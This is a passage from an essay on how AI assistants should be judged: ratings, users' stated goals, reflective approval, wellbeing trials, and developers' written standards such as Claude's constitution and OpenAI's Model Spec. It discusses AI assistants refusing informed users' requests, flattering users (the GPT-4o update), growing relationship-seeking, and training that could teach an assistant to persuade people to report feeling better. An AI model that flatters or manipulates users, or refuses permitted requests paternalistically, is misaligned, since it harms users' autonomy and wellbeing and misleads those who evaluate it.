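Immediate ratings work best when users can see at once whether they got what they wanted. If Hanna asks for a friendlier version of an email, she is the best judge of the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept training on ratings for narrow tasks in which people can easily weigh what matters. Their examples include travel planning and solving math homework. Homework is a doubtful example, though, because a student may be pleased with a correct answer that taught her nothing.

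People's choices are useful evidence because every user gives up time and subscribers also give up money. Choices can also reveal needs that people would be embarrassed to admit in a survey. But they don't show whether a product is good or just tempting, and many people who tried several versions of an assistant chose to continue with the one that flattered them.

Users' stated long-term goals cover months of use, which ratings don't capture. In September, Hanna could tell her chatbot to withhold answers and encourage her to go out. These would be her own instructions, given calmly and without a deadline the next morning.

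Carroll and colleagues give an example of how such instructions can conflict. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it may be enforcing a wish she has sincerely given up, but if it obeys, her first instruction was useless.

Users can also choose a goal because of a wrong prediction. Hanna might ask for long, affectionate chats because she expects them to cure her loneliness. The chatbot could then follow her instructions exactly and still fail to give her what she wanted.

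Another standard is what users would approve of after thinking about it. Hanna may resent an evening of difficult dose calculations but be glad of it after the exam. An evening of flattery could look worse in hindsight, even if it was pleasant at the time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes this standard among five limits on how an AI may influence people. Under this limit, a user looking back at the end of a period of use shouldn't wish that the AI had done something else that was readily available.

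The weakness, as with nudges, is that the AI may have shaped the user's later approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose a second limit, on how far and how fast an AI may change someone's preferences. They measure the change against the preferences the person would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. The other three limits are that an AI shouldn't make people's factual errors worse, shouldn't bring their short-term wants into conflict with their deeper values, and should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

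In Hanna's example, a cap on influence could rule out the companion, which changes both of her values by 2 points. But a cap that strict might also rule out a tutor that gave her a lasting love of pharmacology. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline for education. How much change to allow is still a value judgment. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they haven't tested on users.

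The last standard is measured wellbeing. A randomized trial can reveal effects that users didn't predict and can't detect in their own lives. If an AI companion makes people slightly lonelier on average, a large enough trial will show it, even though user ratings won't, however many are collected.

However, someone has to decide what to measure. Hanna might accept a more stressful term in return for becoming a better nurse, but that would show up as a harm on a questionnaire about her mood. Training an assistant directly on questionnaire scores might also make it good at persuading people to report feeling better.

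Trials are also slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the results of a year-long trial would apply to a version several updates out of date. The company could instead test general features, such as warmth or memory, and hope that the results carry over to later models.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should be evidence for developers, not the target. They propose judging an assistant by the standards of its role, much as people expect a doctor to do more than satisfy patients. A good assistant, in their view:

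- doesn't assume it knows what a person wants
- helps her make an informed decision when a choice is hard, without claiming to know which option is best
- lets her values change without manipulating them
- considers other people, which in Hanna's case would include the flatmate

Paid raters often judge replies against set criteria. A company may ask them whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they enjoyed it. Users who click thumbs up have no such criteria, so companies shouldn't treat the two kinds of rating as equivalent.

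The proposal doesn't settle the difficult case in which Hanna knows all the evidence and still prefers the companion. Providing it would respect her autonomy, but withholding it might protect her other values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should agree on such standards, and they don't claim to have a definitive list.

### The case against overriding users

Users' poor forecasts don't automatically justify letting a company decide for them, because the company has to forecast too. The experts in METR's programming trial forecast badly, and so did the researchers who made students read before using an AI tutor. OpenAI approved the flattering update after its own review.

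Companies also have a financial interest in how this question is answered. A company could refuse a request because it feared a lawsuit, and tell the user it was protecting her. It could also encourage long conversations and say that lonely people need support. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' wellbeing. Users' ability to say no, or to insist on something the company would rather not provide, is one of the few checks on these incentives.

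Even an accurate estimate of the average effect can be wrong for an individual. Suppose an AI companion makes 90 users 1 point lonelier and makes ten housebound users 8 points less lonely. On average, the 100 users become 0.1 points lonelier, so a company that followed the average would restrict the companion, and the housebound users would lose the most. Those users probably know they are housebound, but the company may not, and to find out it would have to monitor their lives more closely than many of them would want.

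A company's mistakes also affect more people. If Hanna misjudges a chatbot, most of the harm falls on her, and she can change her mind. When OpenAI misjudged GPT-4o, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Many people would also object to an assistant that overruled them, even if it were right.

These are strong reasons not to refuse what an informed adult asks for, but much weaker reasons to design assistants around ratings, because a company can't avoid influencing its users. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure how people interact are "never neutral". Someone has to decide how warm a chatbot is, whether it remembers yesterday's conversation, and whether it ends its replies with a question. Hanna never asked for any of these features. If the company picks whichever version gets the best ratings, it is still making a choice that will affect her.

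A company could therefore choose defaults according to their later effects on users and let adults change them, rather than refuse requests outright. When Hanna revises, her chatbot could start with hints and give full answers if she asks. This would protect her less than refusing full answers would, since students tend to switch off optional safeguards when a deadline approaches. But if the company had misjudged what was good for her, she could override the default in a few seconds.

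Refusing an informed request needs much better evidence, and for most of the effects measured so far, that evidence doesn't exist. The average effects on loneliness are small, and nobody can predict which adults will be harmed. The case for limits is stronger for children and people in a crisis.

Giving users more choice isn't a complete solution either. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising several personalities to choose from, since one default can't suit everyone. But users still have to predict how each personality will affect them. If Hanna picks the warmest one in September, she is guessing how it will affect her by December.

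### What developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It says Claude should avoid flattery and shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks Claude for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while also caring whether she has other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it improves their lives, as a good friend does, and not because they feel compelled to.

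This standard is fairly easy to apply to Hanna's revision. She wants to pass an exam that she'll take without AI, so Claude should help her learn to work out doses herself. Her evening chats are harder to judge, because Claude would have to guess what she would endorse, perhaps from a single conversation. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid being too paternalistic. They acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, so the company also benefits when people rely on it.

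*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank replies. A reply can therefore score well for fitting written principles, even if a user would have preferred a more flattering one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update, but this didn't prevent the release because the company's review process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay a launch.

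OpenAI has classified emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment.

Some evidence suggests that models can follow such rules. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of replies that followed its rules on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97% after an update to GPT-5, The Decoder reports, which would mean 94% fewer replies that broke the rules. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies on sensitive mental health topics found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. The two results aren't directly comparable because they cover different topics and models. Both describe ChatGPT's replies, not whether its users became less dependent,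 and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Other evidence suggests that assistants were becoming more like friends. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. Friendliness doesn't necessarily break either company's rules, and these models came out before Anthropic's current constitution. But one would expect this kind of change if companies trained assistants on first impressions.

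Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues could provide a baseline, because it used data from December 2025, the month before Anthropic published the constitution. Repeating the study with a newer model would show whether Claude's replies had changed, though other changes to the model could also explain any difference. Researchers would have to follow users to learn whether they were better off.
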